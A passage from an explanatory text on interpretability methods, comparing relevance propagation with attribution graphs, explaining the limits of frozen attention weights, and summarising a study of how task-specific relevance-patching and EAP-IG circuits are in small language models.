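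| Result | Shares of one score | Shares of one score | Estimated effects of patching | Direct effects between pairs of parts |

LRP rescales the terms at each layer so that they add up to one output score. An attribution graph keeps each term as a separate edge, so it shows what activated a particular feature as well as what raised the logit. However, the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. Where the transcoder fails to reproduce a feed-forward block, the difference goes into an error node, which still has an effect even though it has no interpretation.

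Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph, like the constant-weight rule, can't show why a head attended to a particular token. In the text about Anna's cat and Ben's dog, a graph could show that information about "dog" reached the answer, but it has no edge for how "Ben's" directed attention to "dog". Freezing the weights can also make the predicted effect of removing a feature wrong. Suppose one feature supplies both the key and the value of the first token in the example head. With the weights frozen, removing the feature should lower the output by 1.5. In the actual head, attention shifts to the other token, so the output falls by only 0.5.

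The package lets users set features to other values and observe how the output changes. This is the right check for any important edge, as long as the attention weights can change during the intervention, because freezing them would repeat the assumption made in the graph.

### Are the circuits specific to a task?

A part whose removal does damage may still not explain how a model performs a particular task, since many tasks could depend on it. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for relevance patching and for EAP-IG, a method that averages gradients over several points between two prompts. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of a model's parts. A task's circuit was the set of parts selected in at least half of the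 examples.

When circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing a task's circuit usually lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of parts of the same size and composition, so relevance patching does find parts that matter. But the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own relevance-patching circuit lowered its accuracy by only 5.4 points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. For EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 points.

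The two methods also disagreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 between their scores for the same parts. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Both methods aim to estimate the effect of patching, so at least one must often rank the parts wrongly. The study doesn't show which, because it tests whole circuits by setting them to zero rather than comparing each score with the effect of patching that part.

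Circuits of individual feed-forward neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a circuit hurt performance on its own task far more than on other tasks, but the neurons varied from one example to the next. With relevance patching, the task's circuit typically covered only 4.5% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 78% for heads and blocks. Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits of interpretable features, the kind used in attribution graphs, do not solve the problem either.

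Researchers have traced much of the overlap between tasks to a few feed-forward blocks that appear in nearly every circuit. Such a block can have high relevance for an addition problem, and removing it can ruin the answer, even if it does nothing specific to addition. Finding out what it contributes to addition requires comparing its effects on several tasks.
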